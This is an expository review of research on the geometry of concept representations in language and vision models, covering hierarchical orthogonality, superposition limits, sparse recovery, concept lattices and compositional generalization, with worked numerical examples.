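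It follows that, after whitening, every animal word has the same inner product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". All other words must share a single value too, and moving the origin of the space makes that value zero. This gives the vector a natural length, at which the projection of any animal word onto it is the animal vector itself. Because these vectors have lengths, one can be subtracted from another, which would make no sense for directions alone.

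The main claim is that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference "mammal" minus "animal". The difference raises the probability of mammals relative to other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect the choice between them. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), although the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" overlap, with a cosine of 0.71. Because "mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular vector, the vector for a subcategory is always longer than the one for its category.

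By the same theorem, "bird" minus "mammal" is perpendicular to both "animal" and "animal" minus "plant". In a chain such as animal, mammal, dog, each step from one vector to the next is perpendicular to the step before it. A set of alternatives corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided shape with their vectors as its corners. For mammal, bird and fish, the polytope is a triangle.

### Siblings and grandchildren

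How does this relate to partial orthogonality, which requires residuals to be perpendicular? Write a for "animal" and m for "mammal". The residual of m given a is

m − (m·a / a·a) a.

The main claim is that a·(m − a) = 0, so m·a = a·a. The fraction (m·a)/(a·a) is then 1, and the residual is m − a. Partial orthogonality therefore uses the same difference vector as the theorem.

Two subcategories are therefore partially orthogonal given their parent only if their differences from the parent are perpendicular. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. If "bird" is (1, −1), it satisfies the main claim just as "mammal" does, but the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In three dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The main claim still holds, and the differences are now perpendicular.

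There is some reason to expect negative cosines between the differences obtained by subtracting the parent vector from each subcategory vector. If each category vector were the average of its word vectors, and each word in the parent category belonged to exactly one subcategory, these differences, weighted by subcategory size, would add up to zero. Nonzero vectors that add up to zero cannot all be perpendicular. For six subcategories of equal size with differences of equal length, the average cosine between the differences would be −0.2, and for two it would be −1.

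The theorem guarantees partial orthogonality along a chain. Let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "dog" (1, 1, 1). Removing the "mammal" direction from the other two leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) for "animal" and (0, 0, 1) for "dog", which are perpendicular. This fits the intuition that if you already know something is a mammal, being told it is an animal adds nothing. Park and colleagues say their results confirm and expand the earlier hypothesis that partial orthogonality represents independence of meaning. That seems right for chains, but someone would still have to measure the differences for siblings such as eggplant and tomato.

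### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the theory at scale on Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took the hierarchy from WordNet and kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting plurals, tenses and capitalized forms. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

They estimated each category's vector with a variant of Fisher's discriminant. To check that such vectors exist, they fitted them on 70% of the words and tested them on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the output vectors so that each word got another word's vector, held-out members also scored near 0. This is good evidence that categories have their own directions. The theory also requires birds to score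 0 on the mammal vector, which is a harder test because birds are more similar to mammals than random words are.

The main prediction also held across the noun hierarchy, where the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero. Cosines were also close to zero for successive steps in a chain, for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. They were not close to zero for Gemma's nouns when Park and colleagues centred the output vectors without whitening them, so the result depends on the choice of inner product.

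They also added differences between categories to context vectors and measured how the logits changed:

| Direction added | Change for the same contrast | Contrast within one category | Change for that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

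On average, the contrast within the category hardly changed, but the standard deviations (after the ± signs) are not small. A shift of 1.22 in the logit difference makes one word about 3.4 times as likely relative to the other, so many mammal-reptile pairs did change noticeably. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including the ones they measured, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

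In this intervention, adding a vector to the context vector changes a logit difference by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the two output vectors, whatever the text is. The whole table could therefore be computed from the output vectors without running the model. The geometry affects the model's predictions because the final step consists of these inner products, but the experiment can't show how earlier layers produce the context vector.

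### Where perpendicular directions might come from

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers an explanation based on an idealized model of text. In this model, concepts are yes-or-no variables, and a graph links those that depend directly on each other. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty but not its gender. The next token settles all the remaining concepts, and "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

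The theorem about separated concepts has a short proof. Switching the gender of the next token changes its output vector by Δg, and the inner product of the context vector with Δg is the log odds of female against male. If the text also reveals a second concept that is separated from gender in the graph, and the model has learned the right probabilities, these odds stay the same. The change that the second concept makes to the context vector must therefore have an inner product of zero with Δg.

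This relates a change in the context vector to a change in an output vector. For two output directions to be perpendicular in the ordinary sense, each concept must also have the same direction in both kinds of vector. The study proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, aligns these two directions in a simplified part of the training problem, if the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the context and output directions for the same concept was 0.97 to 0.99. A tendency like this could explain why the ordinary inner product worked reasonably well in LLaMA-2, even though the training objective does not single it out.

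Even dependent concepts were nearly perpendicular in the simulations, perhaps because the vectors become long. If a text rules out "king", the model has to make the probability of "king" almost zero, which requires a large inner product between the context and output changes for gender. The inner product between the changes for two different concepts only has to reflect how much one concept shifts the odds of the other. Suppose all the changes have length 5 and the inner product for a single concept is 25. If a dependence between two concepts requires an inner product of 1.5, the cosine between their changes is 1.5/25, or 0.06, so the directions are nearly perpendicular even though the model has learned the dependence.

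The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. For each of four language pairs, the study compared context vectors for 150 sampled sentences and their translations. The average difference between French and Spanish context vectors aligned more closely with the output directions of related language concepts than with those of unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. The theory also assumes that every combination of concepts has its own token, which isn't true of real vocabularies.

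### Random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the results on hierarchies would have been the same without meaningful categories. The critics ran the original code on two new sets of words. One set grouped emotion words into categories such as joy and sadness, and the other consisted of lists of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". Both sets showed the same orthogonality and polytopes as the animal categories. The animal categories still showed both properties when the critics replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

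Their explanation starts from a space with at least as many dimensions as words, where whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular to each other. If six of these vectors each have length 1, the "parent" can be defined as the average of all six and the "child" as the average of the first three. The parent's inner products with itself and with the child are then both 1/6, so the difference between child and parent is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean.

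Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But whitening minimizes the average squared inner product between them for their total length. The typical cosine is then about 1/√2048, or 0.02, the same as for random vectors, so the six-word argument still holds approximately.

The polytopes are even easier to explain, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a shape of this kind. A more informative test is whether the words in each category cluster around their own corner. Park and colleagues reported that they do in Gemma, with some scatter.

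The critics also found it odd that joy appeared unrelated to sadness, since they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This objection is less convincing because the theory gives every word outside a category a score of zero, and words for joy are outside the category of sadness. The original team replied that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy, and that some texts make words for both emotions more likely.

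Park and colleagues agreed that their first experiments had lacked baselines, and they added several to a later version of the paper. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines were far from zero. This is expected, because if the parent vector p and the child vector c are unrelated, c − p contains −p and so points away from p. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.7. The main claim requires a child's vector to overlap with its parent's by a particular amount, and unrelated vectors don't do that, even in a space where nearly all vectors are close to perpendicular.

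Shuffling the output vectors made the categories meaningless, yet the cosines between parents and differences stayed close to zero, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues explain this by set inclusion, since the child's words are a subset of the parent's, as in the six-word example.

To remove that effect, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real cosines stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2. That is close to the expected value of about −0.19 if all words are perpendicular and the child has a third of the parent's words. The expected cosine is negative because the parent's average contains peculiarities of its own sample, which the child's sample shares only in part. These peculiarities matter less for real animal words, which have something in common that any large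 sample will pick up.

The last control shows that meaning plays a part, but mainly by confirming that the words in a category share a direction, as the held-out words had already shown. It also shows that the words in a subcategory have about as much of the shared component as other members of the category do. The main claim would fail if, for example, mammals scored much higher on the animal direction than insects. The objection also doesn't explain the overlap between sibling categories, which largely disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. The right angle between a parent and the step to its child is much weaker evidence, because averages over nested sets of words produce it almost automatically.

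### Testing the causal inner product in 17 models

The random categories cast doubt on what whitening reveals about concepts. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whitening on a practical task, transferring a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened the source direction with the covariance of the source language's output vectors, rotated it to match the target language, and undid the whitening with the target's covariance. If the causal inner product captures something real about concepts, this should bring the direction closer to the target language's own than rotation alone would.

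A control experiment repeated the procedure with fake covariance matrices, which had the same spectrum (set of variances) as the real ones but along randomly chosen axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and fake whitening did in 51.0%. The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.95), so the particular axes of the real covariance had no detectable effect.

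The experiment doesn't test orthogonality, so it cannot refute the claim that whitening makes separable concepts perpendicular. It also used a separate matrix for each language and did not subtract the mean first, unlike the Gemma study. Still, whitening of either kind hardly helped, which is disappointing for a method meant to find the natural geometry of concepts.

Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. Differences between the output vectors of related words, such as "king" and "queen", lay mostly along axes where the output vectors vary a lot, whereas concept directions in the model's internal states tended to align with axes where the output vectors vary little. They suggest that this lets the model represent concepts without disturbing grammar. In Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models, adding the high-variance part of a concept vector damaged fluency more than adding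 the low-variance part, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not show this pattern.

The formula for converting read-out directions into write directions predicts a similar contrast. With variances of 100 and 1 along two axes, multiplying the output difference (10, 1) by the inverse covariance gives (0.1, 1), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance axis. The agreement is only qualitative, since the formula was not tested.

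### Which changes of basis to ignore

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates don't affect it. Every invertible matrix preserves whether one vector lies in the span of others. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and uniform scaling changes lengths. If two settings of a model's weights compute the same function but give different angles, those angles are a property of the weights rather than of the function.

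By this standard, ordinary cosines between output vectors are suspect, because the output step on its own allows any invertible matrix. The causal inner product does better. If a matrix A multiplies all the output vectors, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the product of two transformed vectors is

(Aa)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Ab) = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

exactly as before. Cosines after whitening are therefore the same in all of these coordinate systems. This is a real advantage, and it holds for the random categories too, so it cannot settle whether the geometry reflects meaning. The cosines also depend on counting every token in the vocabulary equally. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different covariance and different angles.

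Yao and colleagues see the dispute over hierarchies as a question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. For output vectors, there is at least a candidate supported by an argument. But the whitening method applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave open which inner product is right for earlier layers, where most of the model's computation happens.

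## Reading several concepts from one vector

Most of a model's computation happens before the final layer, on vectors that are sums of many concepts. A later layer that uses one of these concepts must recover it from the sum. The number of dimensions this requires depends only weakly on how many concepts the model can represent, and much more on how many are present together and how the layer reads them out.

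### Reading by inner product

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that people usually combine under the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the model's vector is a weighted sum of write directions, and the second is that an inner product with a fixed read-out direction recovers each weight to within a small error. The first claim does not imply the second, and their theorems show how many extra dimensions the second requires.

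Let m be the number of concepts, k the largest number present in any one text, d the number of dimensions and ε the acceptable error. In the simplest arrangement, the directions are random and each concept is read along its own write direction. If every two directions have a cosine below ε/k, then k concepts, each present in the amount 1, together add less than ε to the reading of any other. Suppose d is 4,096, k is 4 and ε is 0.5. The cosines must then stay below 0.125, and by a standard calculation for random vectors, m can be almost 9 million. A concept that is present reads above 0.625 and an absent one below 0.5, so a threshold between these values can separate them.

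Doubling the width to 8,192 raises the number of directions from 9 million to about 79 trillion. If eight concepts are present instead of four, the allowed cosine halves, and holding the same 9 million directions takes four times the original width. In general, this arrangement needs a width of the order of k² log m, where k is the number of concepts present and m is the number of directions.

No choice of directions can do much better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k), even if the write and read-out directions differ. Their proof uses a table of the inner products between every read-out direction and every write direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d because the vectors have d coordinates, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. This holds for every sufficiently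 large group of concepts, so interfering pairs are common. A counting argument then shows that, for some concept, at least 2k others each disturb its reading by more than ε/k. Of these, at least k all raise the reading or all lower it, so a text that contains those k shifts the reading by more than ε.

The same lower bound applies if each concept is either present or absent and the reader only has to decide which. A standard neural network unit adds a constant to an inner product and applies an increasing function. This function never reverses the order of two readings, so the unit can only separate cases that a threshold on the inner product could also separate.

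Such units can still make readings more accurate when concepts are rare, as with the five features in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two concepts that share a single dimension. If one has direction +1 and the other −1, a unit that keeps only positive values recovers the first, and one that keeps only negative values recovers the second, except when both concepts are present. As the concepts become rarer, recovery becomes nearly perfect, while the best linear formula explains only half of each concept's variance.

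### Searching for the active concepts

Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, is about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here, it shows that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery if the read-out can be nonlinear. Of all the sets of amounts that reproduce the vector, the usual method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

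For example, suppose three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in a plane, and only one is present at a time. The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be 1 of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The totals are 1 and 1.4, so the method correctly chooses the third concept alone. Inner products can't recover all three amounts, because a read-out vector for the first concept that was unaffected by the other two would have to be perpendicular to both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

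An inner product uses the same weights whatever else is in the vector, so interference between directions has to be small even for the worst combination of k concepts. The search evaluates all the concepts together and can assign an overlap to the concept that caused it. But it becomes sensitive to noise when directions are similar, and Lu and colleagues use this sensitivity to predict which combinations a model will get wrong.

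*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formulas for a million concepts with 100 present at once. Sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear read-out about 20,000, so a typical width of 4,096 is enough only for sparse recovery. These figures depend on setting the unknown constant factors in both formulas to 1, and the constants matter. With an error of 0.5, the random arrangement described above would need 2.2 million dimensions for the same task, more than the million needed to give every concept its own axis. The comparison shows how the requirements grow, but we can't use it to determine what a particular model can do.

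The lower bound also requires the read-out to work for every possible combination. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) studies how well it works for a typical combination. With random directions, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so their total grows roughly with √k rather than k. The required width is therefore only on the order of k log m. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, with an error of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula allows 26 concepts at once with 99% probability, while the random arrangement guarantees only four if every combination has to work.

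A linear read-out may therefore be good enough for most texts. But the calculation assumes random directions, and in a trained model, related concepts tend to have overlapping directions and to occur together. According to Vompa, it is still unknown how far language models use this kind of storage.

### Similar directions for different concepts

What matters for accurate reading is the inner product between one concept's read-out direction and another's write direction. The angle between two write directions is not restricted directly, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng use this to build a surprising arrangement. Here is a small version of it for "cat" and "happy":

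| Concept | Write direction | Read-out direction |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| happy | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The read-out for "cat" has an inner product of 1 with the write direction for "cat" and 0 with the one for "happy", and the reverse holds for the "happy" read-out. Both concepts can be read perfectly, even though the two write directions are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.9, and the two read-outs are also nearly the same. The write and read-out directions for "cat" have a cosine of only 0.1.

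The example works because all the write directions share a large component along the third axis, which no read-out uses, and all the read-outs share a large component along the fourth axis, where the model never writes. Replacing the 3s with larger numbers makes the cosines more extreme. The same method works for many concepts, with a width still of order k² log m.

This requires long vectors. Each one in the table has a length of about 3.2, so the read-outs greatly amplify any noise along the fourth axis. If no write or read-out direction is longer than γ, the cosine between the two directions for any concept must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and almost no error, the two directions must be almost identical, because two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of 1 only if they are identical. Different concepts must then be almost perpendicular, since each one's write direction is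 nearly the same as its read-out direction. This guarantee weakens quickly as the error grows. With lengths of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the theorem permits a cosine of 0.55 between two concepts.

A large component common to many concept vectors, like the one in CLIP's text embeddings, therefore need not interfere with reading them. The result also means that a concept need not have a single true direction, which matters for interpreting sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few learned directions. They have separate weights for detecting a concept and for adding it back, and researchers have sometimes wondered which weights give the concept's true direction.

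### Combining attributes with "and" and "or"

Many concepts combine simpler ones. A bird of prey, for instance, is something that flies and hunts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes such combinations geometrically, using formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of categories. In this theory, a concept consists of a set of objects and the set of all attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes.

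Xiong represents each attribute by a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if the inner product of its vector with the direction reaches the threshold. The attribute is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes intersect, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller. Combining two concepts with "and" means taking the intersection of their regions.

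"Or" is harder to represent, because the union of two half-spaces is usually not an intersection of half-spaces. The theory instead uses the smallest concept that contains both regions, defined by the attributes they share. This is closer to generalization than to the ordinary meaning of "or". For eagles, which fly and hunt, and wolves, which hunt, it gives everything that hunts. For "things that fly" and "things that hunt", which share no attribute in this example, it gives everything, including sheep, which do neither.

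For example, suppose flying has the direction (1, 0) and hunting has (0, 1), both with a threshold of 0.5. A dove's vector is (1, 0), a wolf's is (0, 1) and an eagle's is (1, 1). Only the eagle exceeds both thresholds, so only it counts as a bird of prey.

If we tilt the hunting direction to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with flying becomes 0.6. The wolf moves to (0.6, 0.8) and the eagle to (1.6, 0.8). The wolf now scores 0.6 for flying and is wrongly classified as a bird of prey. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes the wolf but keeps the dove, which still scores 1. If we then add a third attribute, swimming, with a cosine of 0.6 with each of the other two, a crocodile, which hunts and swims, scores 1.2 for flying. That is higher than the dove's score, so no threshold can separate the animals that fly from those that don't.

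Negative overlap has the opposite effect. If the hunting direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the eagle's vector is (0.4, 0.8), which scores only 0.4 on each attribute. With thresholds of 0.5, the eagle fails both tests, although the dove passes the flying test and the wolf passes the hunting test.

One can correct the read-out for overlap, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3. With the hunting direction at (0.6, 0.8), reading flying along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the dove, 0 for the wolf and 1 for the eagle. The half-spaces therefore work without perpendicular attribute directions, provided the read-outs allow for the overlap.

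### Testing the half-spaces on WordNet

Xiong proves that thresholded attributes always produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a largest common subconcept and a smallest common superconcept. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a table filled in at random, so the proof isn't evidence about language models. Such evidence would need to show whether a model's vectors produce the right lattice.

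The experiments used five parts of WordNet, the smallest containing 1,009 events and the largest 7,704 plants. GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 attributes for each part, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", and labelled every object. Xiong represented each object by averaging the model's last-layer vectors over the words and synonyms for it. He used Fisher's discriminant to find a direction for each attribute, and set the threshold halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute.

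One test was to predict which objects have which attributes. Another was to predict which concepts fall under which others by comparing their scores on all the attributes. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B, in percent. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives.

| Part of WordNet | Attributes: random | Attributes: group averages | Attributes: Fisher | Hierarchy: random | Hierarchy: group averages | Hierarchy: Fisher |
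|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

Attribute scores for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were similar. Mistral did worse on the hierarchy, and the Fisher directions scored 57.1 for plants, compared with 60.5 for the group averages. Larger LLaMA-3 models improved mainly on events and cognition.

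These results show that one direction and a threshold capture many attributes fairly well. An F1 score of 82 still leaves many errors, though, and they add up when a concept requires several attributes. If each test were right 85% of the time and the errors were independent, all five tests for a five-attribute concept would be right only 44% of the time. GPT-4o also produced the labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between two language models.

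The evidence for the operations "and" and "or" is weaker. Xiong took 200 pairs of concepts from each part of WordNet and ranked candidates for their common subconcept and superconcept. The method ranked the correct answers higher than random scoring or averaging the two vectors did. The listed examples are mixed. Generalizing from "sparrow" and "robin" gave the sensible results "avian" and "songbird", but "horse and zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra.

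The formulas for "and" are also inconsistent. The definition combines the attributes of both concepts, but the graded version takes the lower of the two scores for each attribute. If "things that fly" has scores of (1, 0) and "things that hunt" has (0, 1), the result is (0, 0), so neither attribute is required. Taking the higher score would give (1, 1), which matches the definition.

### Overlap among 1,036 concept vectors

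Some overlaps in real models are much larger than the 0.6 in the dove and wolf example. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found cosines of 0.943 between warmth and empathy, 0.887 between warmth and emotional availability, and 0.850 between warmth and care. From there the cosines fell gradually towards the median of 0.163, with no gap to mark off a separate cluster.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the vectors for similar concepts, such as warmth and empathy, are distinct directions or noisy estimates of the same one. They split the stories for each concept into halves, with 500 stories on each side of the contrast, and computed a vector from each half. The difference between a concept's two vectors measures the noise. They corrected this measure for using only half the stories, then compared it with the distance to the nearest other concept. They measured that distance between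 vectors from different halves, so that noise from shared stories couldn't make two concepts look more similar. For every concept in all three models they tested, the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times as far away as noise would explain.

The directions for warmth and empathy are therefore reproducibly different. However, the test can't detect errors that occur in both halves. For example, the stories about warmth may usually involve empathy too, which would inflate the cosine in both halves. The test also doesn't show that the model treats the two concepts differently. Stories about people who are warm but not empathetic, and the reverse, would be a better test of both questions.

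The overlap extends well beyond a few close neighbours. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the 1,036 vectors from layer 25 have 10.3 effective axes, meaning that their variation is as concentrated as if it were spread equally over 10.3 axes. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have about 830. The 10.3 is not a strict limit, since it takes 46 axes to account for 90% of the variation. The mean squared cosine between the vectors is the inverse of the number of effective axes, so a typical cosine is about 0.31 in size. If ten other concepts were present with overlaps of this size and random signs, they would typically shift a reading by √10 × 0.31, or about 1, which is as much as the concept itself contributes. For random directions, the shift would be about 0.05.

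This probably exaggerates the problem for the model, because Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety, many of which are closely related. Also, 1,036 vectors can be linearly independent in 4,096 dimensions. If they are, corrected read-outs can separate them, though with extra noise.

In a search of real chats and web pages using simple readings along the vectors, a language model judge accepted at least one example of every concept. For Qwen, 1,025 of the concepts had 16 or more accepted examples. But Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading may come from a correlated concept. For example, the reading for fear rose as models attempted impossible coding tasks. Frustration or failure might produce the same rise, since the main axis among the vectors runs from bad to good.

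### New combinations

A probe can also work perfectly on the combinations it was trained on and fail on others. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The training texts contain the first and second concepts together, or the second and third, but never the first and third. A probe for the first concept along (1, 0.58) outputs 1 for the first concept, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. Its output is therefore positive for every training text that contains the first concept and negative for the rest. In a new text with the first and third concepts in equal amounts, the output is 0, and the probe misses the first concept.

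Sparse recovery handles this case when given the three directions and the constraint that amounts can't be negative. The sum of the first and third directions is (0.5, −0.87), and the only way to produce this vector from at most two of the concepts is to add one unit of the first and one unit of the third.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same kind of test on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, holding out certain combinations during training. Given the true directions, they could use a standard sparse recovery algorithm to detect a target concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, regardless of the number of concepts. When the algorithm had to learn the directions from the data, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe because the directions it learned were poor.

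Sparse autoencoders also learned poor directions. Replacing their one-step detection with a full search over the same directions didn't help much, so the main difficulty was finding the directions. This is a limitation because nobody has a list of true directions for a language model.

So far, only experiments on artificial data have shown linear probes failing on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their methods on real models, but with ordinary classification tasks that held out no combinations. They know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse recovery with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. Sparse recovery is therefore practical at that scale, but its advantage over the probe is tiny.

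### Whether the model reads the same way

Researchers apply all of these read-outs from outside the model. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a concept by strength. A successful probe supports one of the weakest claims, that the information is present in the vector.

A layer with 10,000 units computes only 10,000 inner products with its input, so it can't read millions of concepts one at a time, even if a good read-out exists for each. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* takes this as a sign that layers do more than extract individual concepts. The model may also use a concept that no linear probe can find. As Vompa points out, other researchers have proved that transformers can perform sparse recovery in several steps, but this doesn't show that trained language models do it.

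An experiment by Vompa comes a little closer to testing how the model itself uses its vectors. Vompa replaced the vectors in layer 18 of Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The loss rose by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step autoencoder, but by only 0.041 with one that found a direction, subtracted it and repeated this 32 times. However, it rose by 0.132 with an autoencoder that adjusted all the amounts together in 16 rounds. Finding concepts one by one apparently preserved more of the information the later layers use, but those layers could still read concepts from the vectors in some other way. A more direct test would use texts for which a linear read-out and a sparse search give different results for whether a concept is present, and check which result the model's answers match.

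## Image encoders and unseen combinations of attributes

The failure of linear probes on new combinations of concepts matters for photographs because most combinations are rare. Many pictures show cats sitting on people and very few show people sitting on cats, but a model that recognizes "cat" and "person" should find both in either picture. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a model can do this reliably only if each vector is a sum of one part per concept and changing different concepts moves the vector in perpendicular directions.

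The theorem is about encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a single vector. Uselis and colleagues tested three families of image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. CLIP's text network supplied the word vectors in the "eggplant" and "tomato" experiments.

### Three demands on the read-outs

Suppose there are k concepts with two values each, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. Each concept has its own linear read-out, trained on some of the combinations. The theorem assumes that the encoder and the read-outs together meet three demands:

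- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the space makes the read-outs give exactly that combination.
- Transferability: read-outs trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all of them.
- Stability: read-outs trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone requires the space to have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, three straight boundaries divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three yes-or-no concepts.

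The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and that gradient descent trains the read-outs on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The training set can be either any set with one more than half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. For six concepts, these sets contain 33 and 7 of the 64 combinations, respectively.

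Stability is the most demanding condition. Without it, the vectors need not be close to a sum of one part per concept. Uselis and colleagues constructed vectors that linear read-outs classify perfectly, although such a sum explains only 32% of their variance.

### Why the directions must be perpendicular

When a straight boundary can separate two groups, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary that stays as far as possible from both. The read-out direction then runs along the shortest line between the groups, where each group includes all weighted averages of its members.

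The bird-of-prey example shows what goes wrong when directions overlap. The dove at (1, 0) flies, the wolf at (0.6, 0.8) hunts, the eagle at (1.6, 0.8) does both, and a sheep at (0, 0) does neither. Suppose we train a read-out for flying on the sheep, the dove and the wolf. The point nearest to the dove on the line between the sheep and the wolf is (0.36, 0.48), so the read-out points along (0.64, −0.48). This is the corrected read-out (1, −0.75) on a different scale, and it correctly classifies the eagle as flying.

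If we train on the sheep, the dove and the eagle instead, the shortest line runs from the sheep to the dove. The read-out is (1, 0), with the boundary at 0.5. The wolf scores 0.6, so the read-out wrongly classifies it as flying, and transferability fails. If the cosine between flying and hunting were 0.3, the wolf would score 0.3 and be classified as flightless, but the two training sets would still produce different read-outs and probabilities, so stability would fail. If hunting is (0, 1), both training sets give the read-out (1, 0).

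The general proof has four steps:

1. Some permitted training sets contain only one example with a given value of concept i. This lone example must lie exactly at the edge of the gap between the groups. By stability, every permitted set gives the same read-out, and every combination is the lone example in one of these sets. The reading of concept i therefore takes only two values across all combinations, and nothing but concept i affects it.
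2. Changing concept j never alters the reading of concept i. Since the reading is an inner product with the read-out direction for i, the change vector for j is perpendicular to that direction.
3. The read-out for i runs along the shortest line from the lone example to the other group. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the combination that differs only in concept i. Changing concept i therefore always adds or subtracts the same vector, whatever the other concepts are, and each representation is a sum of one part per concept.
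4. The change vector for j is parallel to the read-out for j and perpendicular to the read-out for i. The two read-outs are therefore perpendicular, and so are the two change vectors.

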